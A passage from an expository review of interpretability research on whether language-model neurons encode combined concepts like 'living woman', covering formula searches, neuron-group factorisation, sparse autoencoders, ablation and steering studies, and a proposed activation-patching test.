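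The choice of activation threshold can even change a neuron's formula from AND to OR. The earlier neuron $\text{ReLU}(x + y - 0.5)$ outputs 0.5 for one attribute and 1.5 for both, so its formula is "female AND living" with a threshold of 1 and "female OR living" with a threshold of 0.2. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) addresses this by dividing a neuron's activations into several ranges and finding a formula for each. For this neuron, the range around 0.5 contains the people with exactly one attribute (XOR), and the best available formula would be "female OR living", with an IoU of 0.67.

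La Rosa and colleagues also warn that longer formulas can raise the IoU artificially. They recommend reporting several other measures with it. Two of these are equivalent to the neuron's precision and recall as a detector of the formula.

### Shapes and colours in a vision-language model

Colour and shape can vary independently, so they are better suited than scene labels to finding conjunctions. Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and Kulkarni (2025), in *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?*, studied these attributes in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. They made 500 pictures of one to five simple objects, using five shapes, six colours and five positions. For each of 24,576 units in CLIP's image encoder, they took the 30 pictures that activated it most and counted how often each attribute appeared.

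Many of the most selective units favoured several attributes. One responded to circles, squares and the colour pink, and another to circles, pentagons and the middle position. The paper interprets this as superposition. It also finds that the more two attributes share units, the harder they are to separate in CLIP's final output, though it calls the correlation weak.

The top 30 pictures can't show how a unit combines its attributes. A unit that adds "red" and "square" responds most strongly to red squares, just as a dedicated red-square unit does. The dataset contains roughly 50 red squares, enough to fill the top 30 in both cases. The interaction test would distinguish these two kinds of unit. The units are also entries of the MLP's output, after its second matrix, where there is no privileged basis.

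The study's other experiment fits a compositional code better. The researchers gave CLIP the text "a green square" with a picture of a red square and a green circle, and mapped which regions of the picture affected the match. Both objects affected it, which is the same ambiguity as in Thorpe's compositional code. However, a few example pictures can only illustrate the problem.

### Factorising a layer into groups of neurons

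Formula searches examine one neuron at a time, so they can't find groups of neurons that have a clear meaning only together. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (Shafran, Geiger and Geva, 2025) looks for such groups in Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and GPT-2, without choosing the concepts in advance.

They recorded an MLP layer's activations in a matrix $A$, with one row per neuron and one column per token, and approximated it by a product of two smaller matrices:

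$$A \approx ZY$$

Each column of $Z$ is a feature, which here means a weighted group of neurons. Each column of $Y$ gives the strength of every feature at one token. These strengths can't be negative, so the method builds each activation vector only by adding features. The weights in $Z$ can be negative, as activations can. The method is called semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation.

The algorithm starts from random values and updates $Z$ and $Y$ in turn to bring their product closer to $A$. At each step, it keeps only the largest 1% of the weights in each feature, or 5% for GPT-2 Small. A layer of Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons, so a feature can include about 143 of them, far more than the three neurons of the 2023 conjecture. The researchers chose this limit, so it doesn't measure how many neurons the model needs. They compared 1%, 5% and 10%, and 1% worked best overall.

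The main experiments used 200 sentences that GPT-4o-mini wrote about 20 concepts, and the researchers extracted 100 to 400 features from each layer. To test whether a feature detects what it seems to detect, they had GPT-4o-mini describe the texts that activated the feature most, then write five new sentences that fitted the description and five neutral ones. The score was the logarithm of the ratio between the feature's average similarities to the two sets.

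More than three quarters of the features had positive scores, meaning they matched the fitting sentences better than the neutral ones. In Llama, the average score was 2.99 in the first layer and 0.48 in the last. With natural logarithms, these correspond to ratios of about 20 and 1.6. The features did about as well as published sparse autoencoders and better than autoencoders of the same size trained on the same sentences. The second comparison may be unfair to the autoencoders, since the researchers report that training them on so little data was less stable.

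To test steering, the researchers amplified a feature while the model continued the words "I think that". GPT-4o-mini rated the continuations from 0 to 2 for fluency and for how well they expressed the concept. The features scored higher than the autoencoders' features in every layer tested. They often matched or beat a supervised method that subtracts the average activation on neutral sentences from the average on sentences about the concept. The absolute scores were modest. In Llama, the best average across the tested layers was about 0.45 on a measure combining both ratings.

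These results show that groups of neurons can be useful units, at least at this scale. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that systematic large-scale comparisons with sparse autoencoders are still limited. Neither test shows how the neurons in a group combine, which the researchers studied separately.

### Weekdays: a conjunction or a hierarchy?

Features for the seven days of the week shared many of their strongest neurons, and Shafran and colleagues call the neurons common to all seven the core. Each day's feature also had neurons of its own, which they call its exclusive neurons. Saturday and Sunday shared more neurons with each other than with the other days.

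They amplified each set in GPT-2 Large, again after "I think that", and measured how the logits for the names of the seven days changed. A logit is the score the model gives a possible next token before converting the scores into probabilities.

| Amplified neurons | Change for the day itself | Change for the other six days |
|---|---|---|
| Core | +4.7 to +6.0 for all seven days | |
| Monday only | +2.0 | −1.2 to −0.1 |
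| Tuesday only | +0.5 | −3.3 to −2.2 |
| Wednesday only | +2.5 | −4.3 to −2.7 |
| Thursday only | +4.5 | −1.7 to +0.6 |
| Friday only | +1.3 | −2.9 to −1.6 |
| Saturday only | +2.4 | −0.7 to +0.7 |
| Sunday only | +2.6 | −2.0 to −0.4 |

The core raises all the days, while the exclusive neurons raise their own day and lower the others, except that Thursday's also raise Wednesday slightly and Saturday's also raise Sunday. Tuesday's mainly lower the other days, so the exclusive neurons work partly by ruling out alternatives.

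This is good evidence that the model builds a specific concept from a shared part and a specific part. But the concepts form a hierarchy rather than a conjunction of independent attributes. Every Monday is a day of the week, so no input can be "Monday" without also being "day of the week", and one of the four cases needed to measure an interaction is missing. Days in two languages would provide all four cases, since "Monday", "Tuesday", "lundi" and "mardi" cover every combination of two days and two languages.

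A compositional code and a hierarchy would represent living women differently. In a compositional code, the neurons for "living" also fire for living men. In a hierarchy, a shared group of neurons could represent all women, and further neurons, dedicated to the combination, could separate living women from dead women without responding to men. Researchers could tell the two codes apart by extracting features for living women, dead women, living men and dead men, then counting the neurons those features share. In a compositional code, the feature for living women would share some neurons with the feature for dead women and others with the feature for living men.

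Other hierarchies in the study have the same limitation. When the researchers factorised the features again into a smaller number, narrow features merged into broader ones, for example "JavaScript" and "Python" into "programming". In Llama, the 50 tokens a broad feature promoted most included 46% of its narrower features' top tokens, compared with 5% for random features. The researchers didn't report the effect of amplifying the core and a day's exclusive neurons together, so it isn't known whether the two effects are additive.

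### Why sparse autoencoders can merge attributes

Many sparse autoencoders use an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of their latents' activations. This encourages training solutions that represent each input with as little total activation as possible.

Suppose a layer has one neuron for "red" and one for "triangle", and an autoencoder's latents all have directions of length 1. A red triangle produces the activation vector (1, 1). If each attribute has its own latent, the two latents each have an activation of 1, for a total of 2. A single "red triangle" latent can point in the direction $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ and reproduce the same vector with an activation of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41.

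| Object | Neurons | Two latents: total activation | Three latents: total activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red square | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Blue triangle | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Red triangle | (1, 1) | 2 | 1.41 |

The third latent lowers the penalty without increasing the error, even though the layer has no red-triangle neuron. Adding this latent also changes what the other two appear to mean. The "red" latent has to stay off when the "red triangle" latent is on, so it responds only to red things that aren't triangles. All three latents would look dedicated to combinations, although the layer's code is compositional.

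The autoencoder's width limits this effect. Thorpe's sixteen coloured shapes need eight latents if each latent represents one attribute, but sixteen if each represents a pair. A narrow autoencoder therefore has to represent at least some of the shapes by their separate attributes, while a wide one can have a latent for every common combination.

Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom found a pattern consistent with this in GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. They counted how often pairs of latents fired on the same token and grouped the latents that did so unusually often. These groups were smaller and less common in wider autoencoders. The GPT-2 Small autoencoders they compared ranged from 768 to 49,152 latents.

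One group of latents in Gemma fires on the word "of" in phrases about quantities. A "hub" latent is active in every case, and "spoke" latents distinguish "one of", "some of" and "all of". Phrases in between activate a mixture, with the "some of" latent stronger than the "all of" latent for "many of" and weaker for "almost all of". In a sparser autoencoder, with an average of 22 active latents per token instead of 80, a similar group formed more distinct categories. A pressure towards combined units would produce this result, though this is only one example.

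The hub and spokes resemble the core and exclusive neurons of the weekdays. They don't encode a conjunction either, because "many of" falls between "some of" and "all of" on a scale rather than combining their meanings. Clarke and colleagues studied latents from the residual stream, so the result doesn't show how the encoding is divided among MLP neurons.

Social concepts can overlap in a single latent too. In *GPT and Prejudice*, Mahran and Simbeck (2025) trained a small language model on 37 novels by women from the late eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. They tested the latents of its autoencoders with 665 prompts labelled for eleven concepts, including gender, family and marriage. They gave each selective latent a main concept and, if the match was strong enough, a second one. In the last three layers, the average gap between the two scores was only about 23% of the main score. But a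 latent that matches both "female" and "marriage" may simply respond to "wife", which has both labels. Separating the two concepts would require enough prompts about unmarried women and about marriage without women.

### One layer, several descriptions

These methods can give different answers when applied to the same small layer. Suppose the data contain equal numbers of living women, dead women, living men and dead men. One layer has a "female" neuron and a "living" neuron, and another has a separate neuron for each of the four groups.

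| Method | Layer with two attribute neurons | Layer with one neuron per group |
|---|---|---|
| Formula search | "Female" and "living" | "Female AND living" and the three other combinations |
| Factorisation into two features | "Female" and "living" fit exactly | No exact fit; it may merge groups, for example into "women" and "men" |
| Factorisation into four features | Attributes or whole groups fit equally well | The four groups |
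| Autoencoder with an L1 penalty and four latents | Latents for "living woman", "dead woman" and "living man" | The four groups |

In this example, only the formula search always separates the two codes, but that depends on clean neurons and suitable labels. If the same attributes were spread over polysemantic neurons, the search would return unions of unrelated labels. Its results are also biased towards the attributes labelled in the dataset, because an attribute without a label can't appear in any formula.

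Factorisation groups neurons that fire together, whether they encode one concept or separate attributes that often coincide. The result also depends on the number of features. With too few, factorisation can merge neurons dedicated to different groups of people into one feature that looks like an attribute. When the neurons do encode attributes separately, factorisation with enough features can still produce one for each whole group, because the reconstruction error does not favour features for single attributes.

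A wide autoencoder with an L1 penalty tends to find combinations in either layer, so a "living woman" latent is weak evidence for a dedicated neuron. Shafran and colleagues suggest that the narrow latents of large autoencoders reflect how models compose groups of neurons, and aren't necessarily a by-product of training. The red-triangle example shows that the L1 penalty alone can also create them. Arora and colleagues found that neurons are as sparse as latents, which makes it more practical to check a narrow latent against the neurons.

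## What happens when the neurons are changed

A probe can find a "female" neuron that has no effect on the model's output. To test whether a neuron has an effect, researchers change its activation while the model runs and check whether the output changes.

The simplest change is ablation, which fixes the activation at zero or at an average. The effect depends on the value chosen. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 0.4 for men and 1.4 for women. Setting it to 0 removes the gender information, but also gives later layers a value they never receive in normal use. Setting it to 0.4 gives them the signal for a man for every input. Setting it to 0.9, the average over equal numbers of men and women, removes the difference without favouring either. Researchers can also steer a neuron by multiplying its activation by some factor, or replace its activation with the one it had on a different input.

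### The failed ablations of 2023

Gurnee and colleagues tried to show that the model uses the neurons their probes had linked to facts about people. They had the model classify people by gender, occupation and life status, with a few worked examples in the prompt. They then ablated individual neurons, expecting the answers to get worse, but the effect was very limited. The paper mentions this briefly among its negative results and gives no figures.

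It offers two explanations. Earlier layers may already have computed the fact, so the neuron only responds to it. Or several neurons may carry the same fact, so the others make up for the loss of one.

Ablating several neurons at once could show whether they produce a signal or only respond to it. Suppose, as an invented example, that the model answers "female" when the signal in the residual stream's "female" direction is above 2.5. If five neurons each contribute 1, ablating one of them leaves 4 and the answer stays the same, but ablating three leaves 2 and the answer changes. If an earlier layer contributes the full 5 and the five neurons only respond to it, ablating all five doesn't change the answer.

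Researchers should therefore ablate growing groups of neurons, from one up to every gender neuron they can find in any layer. A sudden drop in accuracy after several ablations would suggest that the neurons duplicate one another. If accuracy never drops, the researchers may have missed some neurons. They would then need to locate the earlier computation by removing the gender signal from the residual stream at earlier and earlier layers, until the model stops answering correctly and the neurons stop responding to gender.

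A third possibility for gender is that an attention layer carries information straight from "Mary" to the position where the model gives its answer, without using the neurons at the surname. The test would need names that don't reveal gender, or ablations at every token.

### Single neurons for a language

The same paper had more success with neurons that respond to the language of a text. In Pythia 70M, fixing one French neuron at zero raised the loss on French text by an average of 8% and hardly affected other languages. In Pythia 6.9B, ablating one French neuron raised the loss by only 0.2%. The larger model has about 43 times as many neurons, so it can more easily spread a function across several of them. The paper's plots of gender and life-status neurons come from this larger model, where ablating even a French neuron has little effect.

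Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023), in *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, followed neurons for German through the training of Pythia 70M. They found 229 neurons that at some point distinguished German from English with an F1 of at least 0.85. Ablating most of them one at a time had no noticeable effect on the loss in either language, but ablating one neuron in layer 3 of the fully trained model raised the loss on German text by over 10%.

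This neuron also shows that a neuron can have a high probe score without being important to the model. It detected German with an F1 of 0.9 by the 13th saved checkpoint of training, long before the model relied on it. Ablating it at the 20th checkpoint raised the loss by only 0.4%.

The later layers use the German neuron in a conjunction, recognising and continuing common German three-token sequences only if the neuron has been active. To test this, Quirke and colleagues placed each sequence after 20 random common German tokens, so the preceding text indicated the language but gave no other clue. Ablating the German neuron more than doubled the loss on these sequences.

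They then split the effect into direct and indirect parts. To measure the direct effect, they ablated the neuron but gave all later layers their activations from a normal run, so only the neuron's own contribution to the output could change. To measure the indirect effect, they kept the neuron's own contribution and gave the later layers their activations from an ablated run. On these sequences, the loss came from the indirect effect, as expected if later layers combine "German" with the tokens.

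This shows causally that a model builds a conjunction across layers. It is only partly a conjunction of neurons, because the detectors for the sequences don't line up with single neurons. The researchers chose sequences for which the German neuron mattered, so the result doesn't show how common such conjunctions are. Earlier in training, the model predicted the same sequences about as well without the German neuron. The researchers suggest that the later dependence on this neuron reduces interference by keeping text in other languages from partly activating the detectors.

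### Scoring every neuron at once

Ablating neurons one by one is slow and misses neurons that duplicate each other. Arora and colleagues instead estimated the effect of every MLP neuron in Llama 3.1 8B at once, then tested the highest-scoring neurons as a group, called a circuit.

Their main task was subject-verb agreement. Each example is a pair of inputs, one with a plural subject, such as "The parents", which takes "are", and one with a singular subject, such as "The parent", which takes "is". Some inputs have a distracting noun between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars". The measure $m$ is the logit of the correct verb form minus the logit of the other form.

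The score of a neuron is an estimate of how much it contributes to this difference:

$$\text{score} = \bigl(a(x) - a(x')\bigr)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

Here $a(x)$ and $a(x')$ are the neuron's activations on the two inputs, and the derivative is the change in $m$ per unit of activation. If a neuron's activation is 1.2 for the plural and 0.2 for the singular, and each unit of activation adds 0.3 to $m$, its score is 0.3.

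In a network with many nonlinearities, the derivative at one point may poorly predict the effect of a larger change. The method, called RelP, therefore computes derivatives on a simplified copy of the model. It freezes the attention weights, the factors that rescale the residual stream and the effect of the MLP's nonlinearity at their values for the given input.

The remaining computation is linear except in the MLP layers. In Llama, a neuron's activation is the product of two weighted sums of the input, one of which first passes through a nonlinearity. With the nonlinearity frozen, doubling the input quadruples the activation, so using the derivative to score the neuron's contribution double-counts it. RelP halves the derivative at this step, and the scores then add up to the same total in every layer.

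This kind of neuron can also compute a conjunction without the negative bias that a ReLU neuron needs. If one sum measures "female" and the other measures "living", their product is zero unless both attributes are present.

The scores only select the circuit. To evaluate it, the researchers returned to the original model and fixed the activations of chosen neurons at their averages. Let $m_{\text{full}}$ be the result for the intact model and $m_{\text{none}}$ the result with every neuron ablated. Let $m_{\text{circuit}}$ be the result with only the circuit's neurons working, and $m_{\text{rest}}$ the result with only the other neurons working. Then

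$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m_{\text{circuit}} - m_{\text{none}}}{m_{\text{full}} - m_{\text{none}}}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{m_{\text{rest}} - m_{\text{none}}}{m_{\text{full}} - m_{\text{none}}}.$$

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0. For example, if the result is 5 for the intact model, 1 with everything ablated, 4.8 with only the circuit intact and 1.2 with only the rest intact, then faithfulness is 0.95 and completeness is 0.05.

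Completeness detects the kind of duplication that may have caused the 2023 ablations to fail. If two groups of neurons do the same job, either could be faithful by itself. But ablating one would leave the other working, so completeness would stay near 1.

About 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons were enough for almost perfect faithfulness and completeness. A neuron that appears at two token positions is counted twice, so the number of different neurons is even smaller. The attention layers kept working, so these neurons account only for the MLP layers' part in the task. The connections were much less sparse. Reaching 80% faithfulness took about 100,000 connections among the thousand highest-scoring neurons.

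In an earlier comparison that used an older scoring method, circuits made of neurons were about a hundred times smaller than circuits made of entries of the MLP's output. One would expect this if neurons are a privileged basis and the output entries aren't.

Some of the agreement neurons appear to differ in how many conditions they require. One neuron in layer 17 responds to plural nouns in several languages. Another, in layer 19, has negative activations on plural subjects in English, so it may combine number, grammatical role and language. Arora and colleagues based these descriptions on the texts that activated each neuron most strongly, so we can't tell from them whether the second neuron needs all three conditions or adds them up.

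### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

The most useful case for combined concepts is the two-step question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then combine "Texas" with "capital" to reach Austin. In the chat version of the same Llama model, Arora and colleagues found 257 neurons with high scores on this question. They picked 23 with especially meaningful automatic descriptions and sorted them by hand into six groups.

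| Group | Number of neurons | Layers (numbered 0 to 31) |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 2 | 0, 5 |
| State | 6 | 0, 2, 4, 19, 21, 21 |
| Capital | 6 | 3, 4, 13, 16, 19, 20 |
| Texas | 2 | 6, 21 |
| Say a capital | 4 | 17, 21, 23, 23 |
| Say Austin | 3 | 30, 31, 31 |

They then steered each group by multiplying its activations by a factor between −4 and 4. Steering any group except "state" could change the model's top answer, and the changes fitted the group's supposed role. When they suppressed the two "Texas" neurons, the model named the capitals of other states. The state changed but the answer was still a capital, as expected of a compositional code.

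Changing a single neuron could be enough to change the model's answer. One of the "say a capital" neurons in layer 23 had a high score across 50 such questions, and scaling it between zero and twice its normal activation could switch the top answer from the capital to the state in most of them. The model has nearly as many neurons as Pythia 6.9B, so size alone doesn't explain why the 2023 ablations had so little effect. The neuron's position may matter more. It acts late, when the model is selecting what kind of word to produce, whereas the neurons for facts about people came from probes on the input.

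The evidence for the groups has limits. The researchers chose 23 of 257 neurons because the neurons' descriptions made sense, and they chose a steering factor for each group. One of the "say Austin" neurons is described as "words ending in 'un'", so it isn't specific to Austin.

Even so, the layers in the table count against the one-layer version of the 2023 conjecture. Every group spans more than one layer, and the two "Texas" neurons are 15 layers apart. Neither shares a layer with any of the listed "capital" neurons, and neurons that promote the combined answer come in later layers than both groups.

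Arora and colleagues also looked for neurons that help the model infer a user's gender. In one prompt, a user describes lifting heavy weights at the gym and asks for a made-up Wikipedia summary box, where the model has to fill in a gender. The score of one neuron in layer 24 perfectly separated prompts answered "male" from the others. The best neuron for "female", in layer 25, separated prompts with that answer from the rest with an AUC of 0.90. Other neurons for these two answers ranged from layer 0 to layer 30.

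This is more relevant to "living woman" than the question about Dallas is, because it concerns an attribute of a person. But the researchers didn't steer these neurons, so the scores are estimates of their effect. The gender is also a guess based on a stereotype, not a fact about a known person.

In another test, the model was asked for antonyms in nine languages. Hundreds of neurons strongly tracked the language, but none controlled the language of the answer by itself. In a model of this size, an attribute as simple as "French" may therefore need a large group of neurons, and a test that ablates one neuron per attribute would probably fail even if the code were compositional.

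### Changing a country and a relation together

Replacing two parts of a concept at once is a stronger test than replacing one. If the model encodes the parts separately, its answer should fit the new combination. In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Composable Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran this test on Gemma 2 2B, replacing both countries and relations such as "capital of". They changed sparse autoencoder latents, not neurons, and the autoencoders were trained on the residual stream.

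The researchers first ran prompts about ten countries and three relations: capital, currency and language. In each layer they kept the five most active latents at every token, then linked latents in neighbouring layers whose activity rose and fell together across the prompt. They dropped latents that fire on more than 1% of ordinary text. The links divided the remaining latents into about 70 groups per prompt, called components. Usually only two or three components had much effect on the answer.

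These few components corresponded to the country or the relation in the prompt. Ablating the China component in a prompt about China's capital moved "Beijing" from a probability of 97% to outside the top five answers, which became Madrid, Warsaw, Rome, Paris and Berlin. These are all capitals, so the ablation had removed the country but kept the relation.

In the main test, the researchers asked the model a question in a new wording, ablated the components for concepts in the question, and amplified components for other concepts. For a question about China's capital, replacing China with Nigeria in this way made the model answer "Abuja", and replacing "capital" with "language" made it answer "Mandarin". Replacing both made it answer "English", the official language of Nigeria.

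| What they replaced | Answers that fitted the replacement |
|---|---|
| Country | 96% |
| Relation | 92% |
| Both | 90% |

If the two replacements succeeded or failed independently, both would work about 0.96 × 0.92 = 88% of the time. They both worked 90% of the time, which is close to that, so changing one part doesn't seem to interfere with changing the other. With both replaced, the answer was always right when the target was a capital, but it was right only 78% of the time for currencies and 11% of the time for the currency of Russia.

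This comes close to a causal test of composition. If the model used a separate unit for each pair, such as "capital of China", there would be no reason to expect the same China component to work for all three relations, or two components from different prompts to combine correctly. A probe couldn't have shown this, because it can combine the attributes itself.

The method favours composition in one way. Deng and colleagues defined the China component as the latents shared by China's components for all three relations, which removes any latent specific to China's capital. This probably made little difference for China, since its components from the capital and currency prompts were identical. But the researchers weren't looking for latents dedicated to country-relation pairs, and their study can't rule them out. The model may also have dedicated neurons in later layers that turn "capital"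 and "Nigeria" into "Abuja".

Combining a country with a relation also differs from combining two attributes of one person. The country is the subject of the question, and the relation specifies what to look up about it. "Female" and "living" are both facts the model looks up, and a question about living women requires it to combine the results.

Like the circuit for Austin, the components spread over many layers. Eight of the ten country components began in the first layer, while the relation components appeared only from about layer 14 onward. Country and relation components can therefore combine without starting in the same layer.

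### Grammatical gender in French

The clearest single-unit ablations for gender come from LSTMs, an older kind of network, and concern grammatical gender. In *Sparse Encoding of Grammatical Gender in LSTM Language Models*, Sukumaran, Houghton and Kazanina (2025) trained eight small models on French Wikipedia, each with a different starting point or a slightly different design. An LSTM reads a text one word at a time and carries a memory forward. Its units are entries in that memory, not MLP neurons.

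French adjectives and many participles must agree with the noun, so "la robe est bleue" (the dress is blue) needs the feminine "bleue", not the masculine "bleu". The researchers ablated each of a model's 1,300 units one at a time and tested whether the model still preferred the right form, including in sentences with another noun in between, such as "la robe avec le sac est bleue" (the dress with the bag is blue).

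Each model had between one and five units that strongly affected accuracy. Ablating one could lower accuracy by more than 40% in some sentences with a distracting noun. These units carried the gender from the noun to the word that had to agree with it.

Every noun has a gender and a number, which vary independently, and models differed in how their units handled the two. In some models, a single unit mattered for gender whether the noun was singular or plural, as an attribute neuron would. In at least three others, one unit mattered for the gender of singular nouns and another for the gender of plural nouns, so each tracked gender only in combination with one value of number. The model that the paper describes in most detail had a general gender unit and a second gender unit for plural nouns.

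Networks trained on the same task can encode concepts differently, so a result for "living woman" in one model may not hold in another. A "female" neuron could also matter only for living people.

The ablations also harmed agreement with feminine nouns much more than with masculine ones. The researchers suggest that masculine is the default, which the network produces unless a unit makes it do otherwise. If a language model also has defaults, such as "living" or "male", ablation will reveal neurons for only one value of each attribute. Copying in activations from a prompt about another person avoids this problem, as long as researchers test both directions.

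### A causal test for "living woman"

The dataset *RAVEL* provides a test of this form for other attributes. Researchers run a model on one city, such as Tokyo, and copy selected activations into a run on another, such as Paris. If the copied activations encode only the country, the model should place Paris in Japan but still in Europe.

The result depends on which activations are copied. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, applied this test to Gemma 2 2B. Copying the whole activation vector failed to separate the attributes because it replaces all the information about the city. A method that learned which directions to copy found a separate signal for the country in the middle layers.

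Gender and life status would suit this test better than country and continent, because all four combinations occur in the world. The test could start with a living woman, a living man and a dead woman, matched for period, occupation and fame, whose attributes the model reports correctly. Probes on other people would first identify the gender neurons and the life-status neurons. The researchers would then run the model on the living woman and make three changes:

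1. Copy the gender neurons' activations from the living man.
2. Copy the life-status neurons' activations from the dead woman.
3. Make both changes at once.

After each change, they would ask for the person's gender, life status and occupation in separate prompts. Another prompt would list "living woman", "dead woman", "living man" and "dead man" as options A to D, in varying order, and ask for one letter. The answer would then be a single token that depends on both gender and life status, whereas the model could produce a phrase such as "she was" by handling them one after the other.

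The first change gives the gender neurons the living man's activations, and the expected result depends on which code the model uses. Every row of the table except the last is based on the assumption that the answers depend on the layer being changed.

| What the layer has | Gender | Life status | Combined answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One set of neurons per attribute | Male | Living | Living man |
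| One neuron for each of the four groups | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Attribute neurons and a dedicated "living woman" neuron that determines the combined answer | Male | Living | Living woman |
| Neurons that only respond to facts computed earlier | Female | Living | Living woman |

The second row follows from which neurons count as gender neurons in such a layer. The neurons for living women and dead women would both predict "female", so the researchers would copy both of their values from the run about the living man, where both are off. The neuron for living men isn't in the copied set, so it stays off, as it was in the original run about a woman. The layer then represents none of the four groups, so life status is lost along with gender.

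The third change corresponds to replacing both country and relation. If the code is compositional, the result should be "dead man", even though neither of the people the activations came from was a dead man. Because that answer matches neither source, it would be strong evidence that the model combined the two attributes.

Researchers can tell whether the model combines the attributes only by checking the later layers and the model's answers. The MLP's second matrix is linear, so changing two separate sets of neurons together always changes the layer's own output by the sum of the two separate changes, whatever the neurons encode.

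The test needs two controls. Copying the same number of randomly chosen neurons, with similar differences in activation, should have little effect. The person's occupation should also stay the same after every change. If it doesn't, the selected neurons carry more than one attribute.

Finally, researchers should make each change first in a single layer and then in all layers. The 2023 ablations failed and the later circuits were spread across layers, so changing a single layer may well have no effect. If a change works only when made in all layers, the model does combine separate neurons for "female" and "living", but those neurons don't form the small single-layer group that the conjecture describes.
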